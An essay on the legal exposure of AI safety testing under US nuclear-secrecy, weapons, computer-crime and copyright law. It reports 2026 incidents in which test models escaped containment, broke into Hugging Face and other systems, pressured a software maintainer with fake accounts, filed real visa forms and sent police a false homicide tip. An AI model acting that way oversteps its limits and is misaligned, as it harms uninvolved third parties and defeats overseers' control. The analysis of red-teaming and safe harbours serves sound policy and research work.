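| Disclosing Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, as a current or former federal employee, contractor or licensee | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorised | $12,500 fine |

An evaluator with good intentions can't commit either of the offences that carry a life sentence. The ten-year offence is more worrying because an evaluator with good reason to expect a harmful or foreign use can commit it even without a bad motive. Use by an ally could count, since the phrase "any foreign nation" doesn't exclude allies.

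The $12,500 offence requires no expectation of harm. It applies to contractors of any federal agency and to their employees, though its obvious targets are weapons scientists who reveal secrets. The text in the U.S. Code doesn't confine it to data that they obtained through the contract. Read literally, it could cover a developer that sells its model to the Department of Agriculture, but a court might well read it more narrowly.

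Prosecutors have ten years to bring the more serious charges. Until 1990 they also needed the express direction of the Attorney General, but Congress dropped this requirement, according to notes in the U.S. Code. Another section of the Code lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop anyone who "is about to engage" in a violation. The government used that section against a magazine in 1979.

### The hydrogen bomb article

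*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, concerned an article that freelance writer Howard Morland had written for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. He based it on public material and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. On 27 February, the managing editor sent the department a copy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that part. The magazine said it would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued on 8 March.

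The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the information. The government replied that the article was dangerous because it explained together certain concepts that had never been disclosed together. Judge Warren sided with the government. He accepted that parts of the article had appeared in scattered sources, but found that it also contained vital concepts that weren't public, and that it was more accurate and complete than anything in print. He gave weight to Morland's skill in asking the right questions and telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the weapon takes a large industrial base, but that it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and develop the weapon faster, which is close to what evaluators now call uplift.

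Courts rarely let the government stop a publication in advance, which lawyers call a prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought this case was different because the Papers were historical and the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment from their publication, whereas here a specific statute, the Atomic Energy Act, prohibited the disclosure. He relied above all on what he called a "disparity of risk": wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe a constitutional right, which a later court could correct, but wrongly ruling against the government might help to bring about a nuclear war. He offered mediation by a panel of weapons scientists, media representatives and a lawyer, but the two sides did not agree to it, and he issued a preliminary injunction in late March.

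The injunction lasted about six months. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), on 1 October, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. Independent experts argued that the article contained no "secret" to building the bomb, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*.

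Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for decisions about classification. If so, the precedent is weak, because Warren was a trial judge who decided, on written statements and without a trial, that the government was likely to win. No higher court ruled on whether he was right, and his decision binds no other court. The case was a civil suit to stop publication, so it also did not settle what a prosecutor would have to prove to convict Morland.

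Before Morland, in 1976, a Princeton undergraduate named John Aristotle Phillips designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. Phillips, a self-described below-average physics student, wanted to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. Zhang and Henderson report that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Nobody built the bomb, so the quality of the design is uncertain, and the episode produced no court ruling. Zhang and Henderson use the case as a benchmark, arguing that models become more likely to produce Restricted Data as they approach the general abilities of a physics undergraduate. Today's best models are already well beyond that level.

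### Four hard cases

Suppose a tester at a US developer gets a new model to produce a detailed, correct design for part of a nuclear weapon, and a court would accept that the design is Restricted Data.

The tester has acquired the design, but that is a crime only if she meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. The company may also have communicated the design to her through its model. Zhang and Henderson think a model's output may well communicate Restricted Data if it contains instructions for a nuclear bomb. Even so, the company has little reason to believe its own safety tester will use the design against the country, so the test itself looks fairly safe legally.

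The company then stores the transcript. None of the offences in the table covers keeping Restricted Data, but the Espionage Act also applies, and it punishes people who wilfully retain national defence information they aren't entitled to have. Applying it to the output of a company's own model would be novel, and a company that promptly told the Energy Department would have a good defence. It is less clear how the company should protect the file. Under the department's rule, the holder must guard possible Restricted Data at the highest level it might need until a trained classifier has reviewed it. But the department wrote in 2018 that the rule applies to federal agencies and to private entities with access to Restricted Data, and that there are very few such entities. It is unclear whether an AI company that has come across a design by accident is one of them.

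Next, the company shows the transcript to an outside contractor, which is plainly a communication. If the contractor is an American firm that has promised secrecy, the company again has little reason to expect harm. A foreign expert is riskier, because the law covers an advantage to any foreign nation and the disclosure may also be a deemed export. If the company holds a federal contract, its good intentions may not help, because the $12,500 offence requires only that it had reason to believe that the design was Restricted Data and that the contractor had no authority to see it. The company probably hired the contractor because it suspected that the design was real.

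Publishing the model's weights is the most dangerous step. Zhang and Henderson argue that the weights may be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear information from them. If the company keeps the weights and can filter the answers, they think perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. After publication, foreign governments can download the weights and the company can't take them back. A company that read the transcript before publishing also has a documented reason to believe that a foreign nation could benefit.

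The Act therefore does little to punish a well-run test, but as with criminal liability under the export rules, the results can be used to prove what the company knew when it released the model. This has some merit, since a company that knows its model contains a bomb design shouldn't publish it. But it also gives competitors a reason not to test their own models, which may be just as dangerous.

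### Doubts about applying the Act to AI

Zhang and Henderson see a high chance of liability when a model outputs Restricted Data, even if the model assembled it from public sources. They don't think developers can count on lacking "reason to believe" that someone would misuse the data. In their reading, once Warren found the article potentially harmful, he assumed the editors had reason to believe it would be, without examining what they had expected. Developers have also warned in public that their models may pose CBRN risks, as Anthropic did in October 2024, and a court could hold such warnings against them.

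This seems too strong, because the editors of *The Progressive* had much more than general warnings. Before the government sued, senior officials told them by telephone and in person that publication would help foreign nations and violate the Atomic Energy Act. A developer that has had no such conversation is in a different position. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes that it might be difficult to establish in advance that a developer had reason to believe its model would harm the country or help a foreign state. It also says the government is somewhat unlikely to use the Act to create a licensing system for AI without new legislation.

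Models also make mistakes. Warren stressed that the public literature contained no correct description of the type of design used in US hydrogen bombs. A flawed design is arguably still "data concerning" weapons design, but it would be harder to show that a foreign nation could gain from it.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) discuss a scheme for classifying AI research, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. They conclude that using it to stop publication would be a classic prior restraint under the First Amendment. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with models, but not model weights. The Institute for Law & AI gives a reason for treating weights differently, which is that they are instructions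 to a computer and humans can't read them.

If that is right, the government would have a better constitutional case against a developer that publishes weights than against one that publishes a transcript. But a working nuclear weapon design is a very strong example of an irreparable threat. A transcript containing one is the kind most likely to get a developer into legal trouble, and the developer would be unwise to rely on the First Amendment to protect it.

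### Biological, chemical and explosive weapons

Biology and chemistry have no equivalent of Restricted Data. No federal statute makes a privately written recipe for a toxin secret from the moment it exists.

The main biological offence, 18 U.S.C. § 175, covers anyone who knowingly develops, produces, acquires or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to do so. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Work done for prevention, protection, genuine research or another peaceful purpose does not count as being for use as a weapon. A lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that such purposes don't reasonably justify.

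Section 229 of the same title bans chemical weapons and bans helping anyone "in any way" to make or use one. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as research or protection, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

Section 842(p) comes closest to punishing speech. It covers teaching someone to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information on how to do so. The person must either intend the information to further a federal crime of violence or know that the particular recipient intends to use it that way.

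These conditions already protect nearly all text-based testing. A tester who asks a model about nerve agents does not possess the chemicals, intend anyone to commit violence, or knowingly help anyone who does. A bigger concern for her than any of these offences is the export rules' ban on supporting weapons programmes, which uses a "may assist or benefit" test.

The government could argue that a developer "knowingly" assists weapon-makers by releasing a model that it has found to be useful to them. The Institute for Law & AI calls this a novel use of the biological and chemical weapons laws. Past cases have typically concerned people who had, or supposedly had, agents, weapons or delivery systems, and it is unclear whether courts would treat creating a general-purpose tool as knowing assistance. Such a finding would help the government's argument a little, but knowing that a model could help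 somebody is different from knowing that it is helping a particular person. A company would be at greater legal risk if it kept serving a customer after its monitoring showed that the customer was planning an attack.

Human uplift studies carry more legal risk when volunteers perform real laboratory procedures, because somebody has to possess the materials. The research exception should cover a well-designed study, but it depends on facts that a prosecutor could dispute, such as why the researchers chose a particular organism, why they needed so much of it, and why they let beginners handle it. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by using harmless organisms instead.

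Researchers who need actual agents or toxins for laboratory work face further rules. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates the possession, use and transfer of certain dangerous agents and toxins, whatever the purpose. The smallpox statute, 18 U.S.C. § 175c, has no general research exception. Only the Secretary of Health and Human Services, or someone acting under the Secretary's authority, may make or possess the virus, and anyone else who does so faces a minimum sentence of 25 years. Laboratory researchers would therefore gain more than text evaluators from a safe harbour in which an agency approved the organism, the quantity and the protocol in advance.

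### Leaving nuclear tests to the government

Anthropic has avoided much of the nuclear problem by letting cleared officials do the testing. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has assessed the company's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Its experts already know the secrets, so they can tell a correct design from a plausible but wrong one, and they can legally discuss the design with each other. In 2025 Anthropic and the NNSA announced a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, with 96% accuracy in early tests.

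Anthropic doesn't publish the results of the assessments and may not know them in detail. The company has said the agency shares only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect nuclear information. Officials have good legal reasons to be vague. If a government tester explained to an uncleared engineer why an answer was right, she could be committing the $12,500 offence. The Code of Federal Regulations also forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, because confirming it can do damage.

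An engineer may therefore learn that a model failed without learning which answer was dangerous. The engineer can still block the whole subject, but then the model may also refuse to help a student with reactor physics. Clearances for the company's staff would help, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that the government already has a permit system for access to Restricted Data. But very few private entities have that access, and foreign staff would rarely qualify.

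Smaller companies may not get even this much. Zhang and Henderson say that backchannel conversations with the government might work for a handful of big developers, but that smaller ones will need a clear process as their models reach the same thresholds. A small company that plans to publish its model's weights most needs a government test, because it can't take them back once they are released, but it may be the least likely to get one. Neither federal testing channel easily meets this need, because the Commerce Department centre leads only unclassified evaluations and the new classified process covers only cyber abilities.

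### Proposals for guidance and protection

Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy, and to tell developers how to evaluate their models. They also want an established route to government testing for open models that might contain nuclear information and for AI systems that could reconstruct secrets by doing research on their own. They would leave this to the federal government, partly because the Act may already override state laws on nuclear information.

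They are not sure that secrecy is the right tool in the long run. They suggest that if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governance should perhaps focus less on restricting information and more on later steps towards a weapon. Phillips had the same thought in 1976 when he called for tighter control of plutonium.

Their guidance would make the law clearer, but it would not protect anyone from prosecution. The export proposals from Bloomfield and colleagues and from OpenAI both cover nuclear risks, but an exemption from the export rules would not authorise anyone to communicate Restricted Data, which a separate statute governs.

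A useful protection could be narrow. A developer most needs help when it has a transcript that appears to contain a weapon design and wants to know whether the design is real. *The Progressive* asked the Energy Department that question and ended up in court. The department could name an office to receive such transcripts, and the Justice Department could promise not to prosecute a company for running the test, storing the result securely or sending it in. The promise should not cover publishing the model's weights, because no one could recall the design afterwards. Officials could adopt this policy quickly, but only Congress could grant immunity.

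## Computer-crime law and cyber tests

In a badly contained cyber evaluation, the model can break into computers outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. The main US law against such break-ins is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Congress wrote it with human hackers in mind, and lawyers disagree about whether anyone committed a crime in these cases.

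### Authorisation and intent

The CFAA covers almost every computer connected to the internet. Its broadest offence is intentionally accessing such a computer without authorisation, or beyond the access allowed, and obtaining information from it. Other offences concern damage, which includes altering data or making it unavailable. Intentionally causing damage by knowingly sending code or commands can bring ten years in prison, while recklessly causing damage through intentional unauthorised access can bring five. Victims can also sue under § 1030(g), usually if the violation cost them at least $5,000 in a year, including investigation costs.

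Authorisation must come from whoever controls the computer. Software has no state of mind in law, and courts base a company's intent on that of its employees, so intent must belong to a person.

A developer that tests a model on its own machines can authorise whatever the model does to them, and can give a contractor the same permission in writing. A test on rented cloud servers also needs the cloud company's agreement, because an attack could spill over to other customers. With these permissions in place, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) hardly affects a test that stays on the authorised systems.

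If the model gets into a third party's system, the access is clearly unauthorised, and the developer's defence is that nobody intended it. An outside evaluator who breaks a developer's terms of use certainly intended to use the model, so her defence is that the developer had authorised her access and that nothing she typed afterwards changed that.

### The 2026 testing incidents

The best-known intrusion happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals, and several models left the test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*, the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials, so it affected Hugging Face's users as well as the company.

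Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible until OpenAI identified its own models five days later, according to *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* KQED reports that OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement about the incident. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue. Nobody had brought criminal charges by mid-October, but the California Attorney General had begun an inquiry that also covered an OpenAI intrusion into an Australian government health website, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. The CFAA and California's computer-crime law both apply to OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face, and Australian law could apply to the one at the health website.

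OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that Anthropic found its models had entered the production systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) attributes the intrusions to human error and says experts consider them less serious than the one at Hugging Face. Meta has disclosed a similar incident.

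In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute disclosed the accident in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and reported that no harm resulted. No charge or lawsuit is publicly known.

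A British body ran that test, so British law is the natural starting point. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime only if the person knows it is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers reckless impairment of a computer, but it too requires the person to know that their act is unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, sees a possible gap in the Act where someone releases an agent recklessly or negligently. If the maintainer or the project's servers were in another country, that country's law could also apply.

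It is also debatable whether the model "accessed" anything without authorisation. Many software projects invite contributions from the public, and a maintainer can refuse a bad one. The fake accounts probably broke the hosting site's rules, but that is different from breaking into the site.

Anthropic next disclosed that, during tests, its models had filed 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas on the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. None had been processed when Anthropic found them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Cross (2026) explains in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the forms were incomplete and that the models had turned to the real site after practice versions failed to load. The models also tried to get into a range of government websites and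 sent Philadelphia police a fake tip about a homicide, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026).

US law applies to all of these tests, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits the visa forms badly because anyone may fill in a public form. A prosecutor would more naturally turn to the laws against false statements to the government, and to Pennsylvania's law on false reports for the homicide tip. Both require the speaker to know the statement is false. The attempts to get into other government sites are closer to hacking, though an attempt charge also requires intent. Nobody is known to have faced a charge or a lawsuit over these tests. The White House responded by telling AI companies to report such incidents and repair the harm.

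The dates of the applications don't help Anthropic, because 19 of the 20 came after the July disclosures, when every developer knew that a test could reach real systems by mistake.

### Whether anyone broke the law

A human who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems in this way would be committing a crime, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, worries that an agent could do the same and "no one could be liable under current law". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays his remark from Bloomberg. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking prosecutions in some cases. He said consumer-protection law and ordinary state tort law could still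 support civil claims, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

Cohen and colleagues think a developer could face a criminal case for recklessly causing damage. A developer that disables a capable model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws, and leaves it some connection to the outside world has arguably disregarded a known risk. They cite two cases in which a court accepted a CFAA claim over damage the defendant had not intended. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a student released a self-replicating program that spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him, and an appeals court upheld his conviction. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a remote software update allegedly damaged a customer's car, and the court let the claim proceed.

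One weakness in the theory is that the offence requires intentional access, although recklessness is enough for the damage. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the car, but OpenAI was trying to keep its models away from other people's computers. Neither precedent would make OpenAI's access intentional unless a court reads "intentionally accesses" very loosely. A prosecutor would have a much better case against a tester who saw the model enter a stranger's system and let it carry on.

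It is also debatable whether the Hugging Face test was reckless. Above the Law, a legal news site, compares it to removing the brakes for a crash test. Turning off safeguards is standard practice for measuring what a model can do, and OpenAI neither told its models to attack Hugging Face nor wanted them to escape. However, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* notes that OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting this behaviour. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so evidence that a company foresaw the risk can hurt its defence.

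Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risk assessment, the containment they relied on and who approved it, because such a record can defeat a claim of recklessness. It will do so if the company dealt with the risks it listed, but it would help the prosecution if an engineer warned about an open connection and nobody closed it.

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directed the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order makes prosecution of such crimes more likely, but it cannot change what prosecutors have to prove.

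A victim who sues under the CFAA faces the same problem over intent, because § 1030(g) requires a violation of the Act. The subsection also bars claims for negligent software design, and a developer would surely argue that this includes claims over a badly safeguarded model. Hugging Face would probably have had a better chance with an ordinary negligence claim.

In criminal law, Weil's worry seems justified for a genuine accident, but he goes too far if he means that victims have no civil claim against anyone. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, likewise reports that existing law may offer no clear-cut answer.

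### The Hawley-Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) so that companies could be liable for hacking by their AI agents. Sources differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that they had, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) describes only a plan to do so. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress.

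*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a US senator's bill on liability for AI agents. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

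This removes the need to find a human who intended the break-in, but for developers it replaces intent with something close to negligence, an unusually low standard for a crime. Hawley had earlier described the bill as making AI companies liable for "reckless design", according to Roll Call. A developer can be careless without being reckless, so the final wording could determine whether careless developers are liable.

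The bill would remove one reason to avoid testing, but it could also expose developers who run cyber tests to liability. Under several of the laws discussed earlier, a company that tests its model acquires knowledge that a prosecutor can use. The bill's "should have known" standard is an improvement because a company couldn't protect itself by declining to test. But a developer running a cyber test deliberately turns off the model's safeguards to find out how well it can hack. If the model escapes, the developer's defence is that its containment was a reasonable precaution even though the safeguards were off. The announced terms contain no separate rule for tests. Congress could solve this by stating that adequate containment, monitoring and a working means of shutting the test down count as reasonable precautions.

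At the hearing, Ohm also suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack, and imposing strict liability for serious injuries or deaths linked to one. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

### Outside evaluators and terms of use

An outside evaluator can face legal risk just from typing prompts into a chat window. Developers' terms of use generally forbid attempts to elicit dangerous answers, but red-teamers have to make such attempts. If breaking the terms ended an evaluator's authorisation to use the model, each prompt could be a federal crime.

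The Supreme Court made that reading much harder to defend in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to search a licence-plate database, against his department's rules. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and the Act does not punish people for using permitted access for a bad purpose. It compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. By analogy, an evaluator with a valid account is authorised even if her prompts break the rules.

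The Court left open whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized or whether a contract can too. An evaluator faces more legal risk if it opens an account under a false name after the developer has closed its earlier one. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company violated federal computer-crime law by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. The developer can also sue for breach of contract, and it can close an account without going to court.

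Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues considered the last of these a serious obstacle to research. Their March 2024 paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked developers for two voluntary commitments. The "legal safe harbour" was a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that followed the company's policy for disclosing flaws. The "technical safe harbour" was a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such research, since a suspension would stop them from testing the model even if the company took no legal action.

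Their evidence came from their own experience and from informal discussions with colleagues. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Some researchers waited to see what others got away with before starting work, or picked less sensitive problems. Others shared findings only with close contacts because they didn't know what they could safely publish. This shows that some people who do this work were afraid, but not how much research their fear prevented.

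The proposal covered publicly available models, so it would do little for an outside contractor invited to test an unreleased model for CBRN risks. The contractor's agreement with the developer normally gives her the permission she needs, but an independent researcher who finds that a released model helps with toxins has no such agreement.

#### Who decides what counts as good faith

Longpre and colleagues did not want the company to be the only judge of good faith, and they quoted a warning from civil-society groups that companies must not "mark their own homework". A company has a conflict of interest when someone finds a flaw in its product, and its promise not to sue gives researchers little protection if it can call unwelcome research bad faith. Longpre and colleagues also saw favouritism in existing access programmes. Researchers had the strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees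 improved their chances of getting access, and applicants without connections might hear nothing.

One proposal offered developers two ways to share decisions about researchers' accounts. A developer could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which researchers should have protected accounts, or it could keep control of accounts and give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

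Developers can reasonably object to waiting for an outside panel before suspending an account over prompts about dangerous material. A researcher's prompts about nerve agents can look exactly like a poisoner's, and the delay may help the poisoner. This is a good reason to let the company suspend the account first, but not to give it the final say. Approval in advance would suit CBRN research better than an appeal weeks later, because someone would have checked the researcher before the alarming prompts arrived.

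Letting universities decide creates a different bias. disclose.io, a group that campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, warns in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) that rules built around "verified" organisations leave out people who work alone. Any scheme based on vetting would need a way for them to qualify.

#### The Justice Department's policy

Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA charges over good-faith security research. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), the defendant must have both intended to do such research and actually done it. The department defines the term as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety. It also tells prosecutors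 not to charge someone only for breaching a public website's terms of service.

This is only a non-enforcement policy, and by its own terms it creates no enforceable rights. It also covers only the CFAA, so it doesn't protect a researcher who shows an export-controlled transcript to a foreign colleague.

It is uncertain how much AI research the definition covers. A jailbreak that exposes other users' data is plainly a security flaw, but a model that gives accurate advice about a pathogen may be working as designed, and some people would call that a safety problem instead. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay researchers to find flaws, asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Its chief legal and policy officer says the policy's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good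 faith’ AI research*.

#### Copyright law

A separate law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, bans bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Copyright Office reviews temporary exemptions from the ban. One exemption covers good-faith security research, but it is explicitly not a safe harbour from other laws, including the CFAA.

In 2024 researchers asked for a further exemption for testing generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office recommended against it. It found that the obstacles they described came mostly from terms of use and account suspensions, which an exemption from the copyright ban would not remove. It suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act. That was a fair reading, and it supports Longpre and colleagues' emphasis on accounts. The exemption for security research is now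 up for renewal, and the Office took comments until 28 September 2026.

#### HackerOne's framework and the state laws

In January 2026 HackerOne published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, and to support them if a third party makes a claim over research the company authorised. The safe harbor covers AI safety and unexpected behaviour as well as ordinary security flaws, so it is broader than the Justice Department's definition.

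The framework is voluntary and protects only researchers who test a company that has signed up. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside research. OpenAI selects members of its red-teaming network from applicants and commissions their work, which takes some members five to ten hours a year. Anthropic supports public disclosure of flaws but asks researchers to coordinate the timing with the company. Both practices have sensible uses, but they give developers control over who tests their models and when the public learns about flaws.

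A disclose.io review of ten frontier-AI bills in seven states, including laws already passed in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut, found no safe harbour for good-faith, authorised security research that uses a frontier model. It also found that none creates an offence for researchers. The laws regulate large developers, and most apply to catastrophes involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

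disclose.io's concern is indirect. A developer that has to plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks has another reason to refuse any request that resembles one, even from a researcher with permission to test the target. The group acknowledges that this is an inference and that developers were already refusing such requests. During the Hugging Face intrusion, the company's own responders found that commercial models' safeguards blocked their analysis, and they used a model on their own machines instead. That was a real cost to a victim, but the state laws didn't cause it.

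Connecticut's law has the best wording because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond the access granted, which excludes authorised tests. disclose.io wants other states to copy this definition and add a sentence stating that nothing in the law requires developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user has permission to test. Both changes would be easy to make and wouldn't weaken victims' legal protections. They wouldn't protect a developer whose model escapes and breaks into someone else's system, because the system's owner gave no permission.

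### People who never agreed to the test

All these protections depend on someone's consent. A developer can promise not to sue a researcher who attacks its model, but it cannot waive claims that belong to others, such as Hugging Face or a volunteer who maintains a software project. A company that adopts HackerOne's framework promises to support researchers against third parties, but it cannot waive those parties' claims.

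The Justice Department's policy is poorly suited to accidents. Protection depends on whether the researcher designed the work to avoid harm, so someone who makes an honest mistake can still be protected. But the policy is written for people who access a computer in order to test it. Nobody at OpenAI set out to test Hugging Face's security, so a prosecutor could decide that the policy does not cover the intrusion, even though OpenAI's intentions towards Hugging Face were more innocent than those of a researcher who chose it as a target.

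A legislature could reasonably protect a tester from prosecution for a genuine accident while still letting the victim claim compensation. Prosecuting a careful company for a mistake does little good, and fear of prosecution may discourage tests that would find a dangerous ability before release. But it makes little sense for a stranger to bear the cost of the accident when the developer chose to run the test, decided how to contain it and benefits from the results.

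Before the test, a company seeking the protection should have to separate the model from outside systems, arrange for someone to watch it, and have a reliable way to stop it. If the model escapes, the company should have to stop the test, keep the records and tell the victim quickly. Telling the victim matters most, because two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not detected the intrusion and could not change their passwords or make a claim until Anthropic told them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would not fix this problem. Its reporting duty covers only events outside red-teaming and other structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

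A test that deliberately targets a live system without the owner's permission should get no protection, however useful the results. Otherwise a company could run tests on strangers' networks and claim that any harm was accidental.

Two problems remain even with these conditions. First, some harm barely qualifies for legal compensation. A volunteer who spends a weekend dealing with malicious code and fake accounts may fall far short of the CFAA's $5,000 threshold, so a right to sue would be of little use without a fixed payment or a simple claims process. Second, some testers can't pay. A large developer can afford to compensate a company such as Hugging Face, but one escape might bankrupt a small outside evaluator. Requiring insurance would protect victims but could exclude the independent researchers whom Longpre and colleagues wanted to help. A developer could cover the evaluator's liability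 for tests it commissions, but an independent researcher who runs an agent with internet access would have to find insurance or keep the agent offline.

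## Civil liability and proposals to limit it

A released model can harm many more people than an escape during testing, and the victims can sue the developer under ordinary state law without proving a crime. Their lawyers would want the evaluation records because they show what the company knew before release. OpenAI has asked for liability relief for companies that work with the government on testing. The Trump administration and some members of Congress want developers to stay liable, though they disagree about whether current law is enough.

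### How a test result helps the victims

In the earlier toxin example, a developer tightens a model's safeguards after a bad result, tests again and releases it, and someone later uses it to poison people. The victims would probably sue for negligence, which would require them to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their injuries. Strict liability would suit them better because they wouldn't have to prove carelessness. But Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, the victims would need to show that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

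Testing a model for misuse may make its developer easier to sue, because the evaluation report can be used as evidence. A company generally has to pay only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen, and a transcript in which the model explains how to make a toxin is strong evidence of foresight. Foresight matters even more when a criminal does the damage. Courts often hold that a stranger's deliberate crime breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the injury, but they are less willing to do so if the defendant had good reason to expect the crime. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has told senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI.

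The victims must also show that the model made a difference, and the company will reply that the poisoner could have found the recipe in a library. If an uplift study found that the model helped volunteers a lot, the victims would have evidence they could hardly produce themselves. A small effect would help the company. Neither result would be conclusive, because the study tested volunteers rather than the poisoner.

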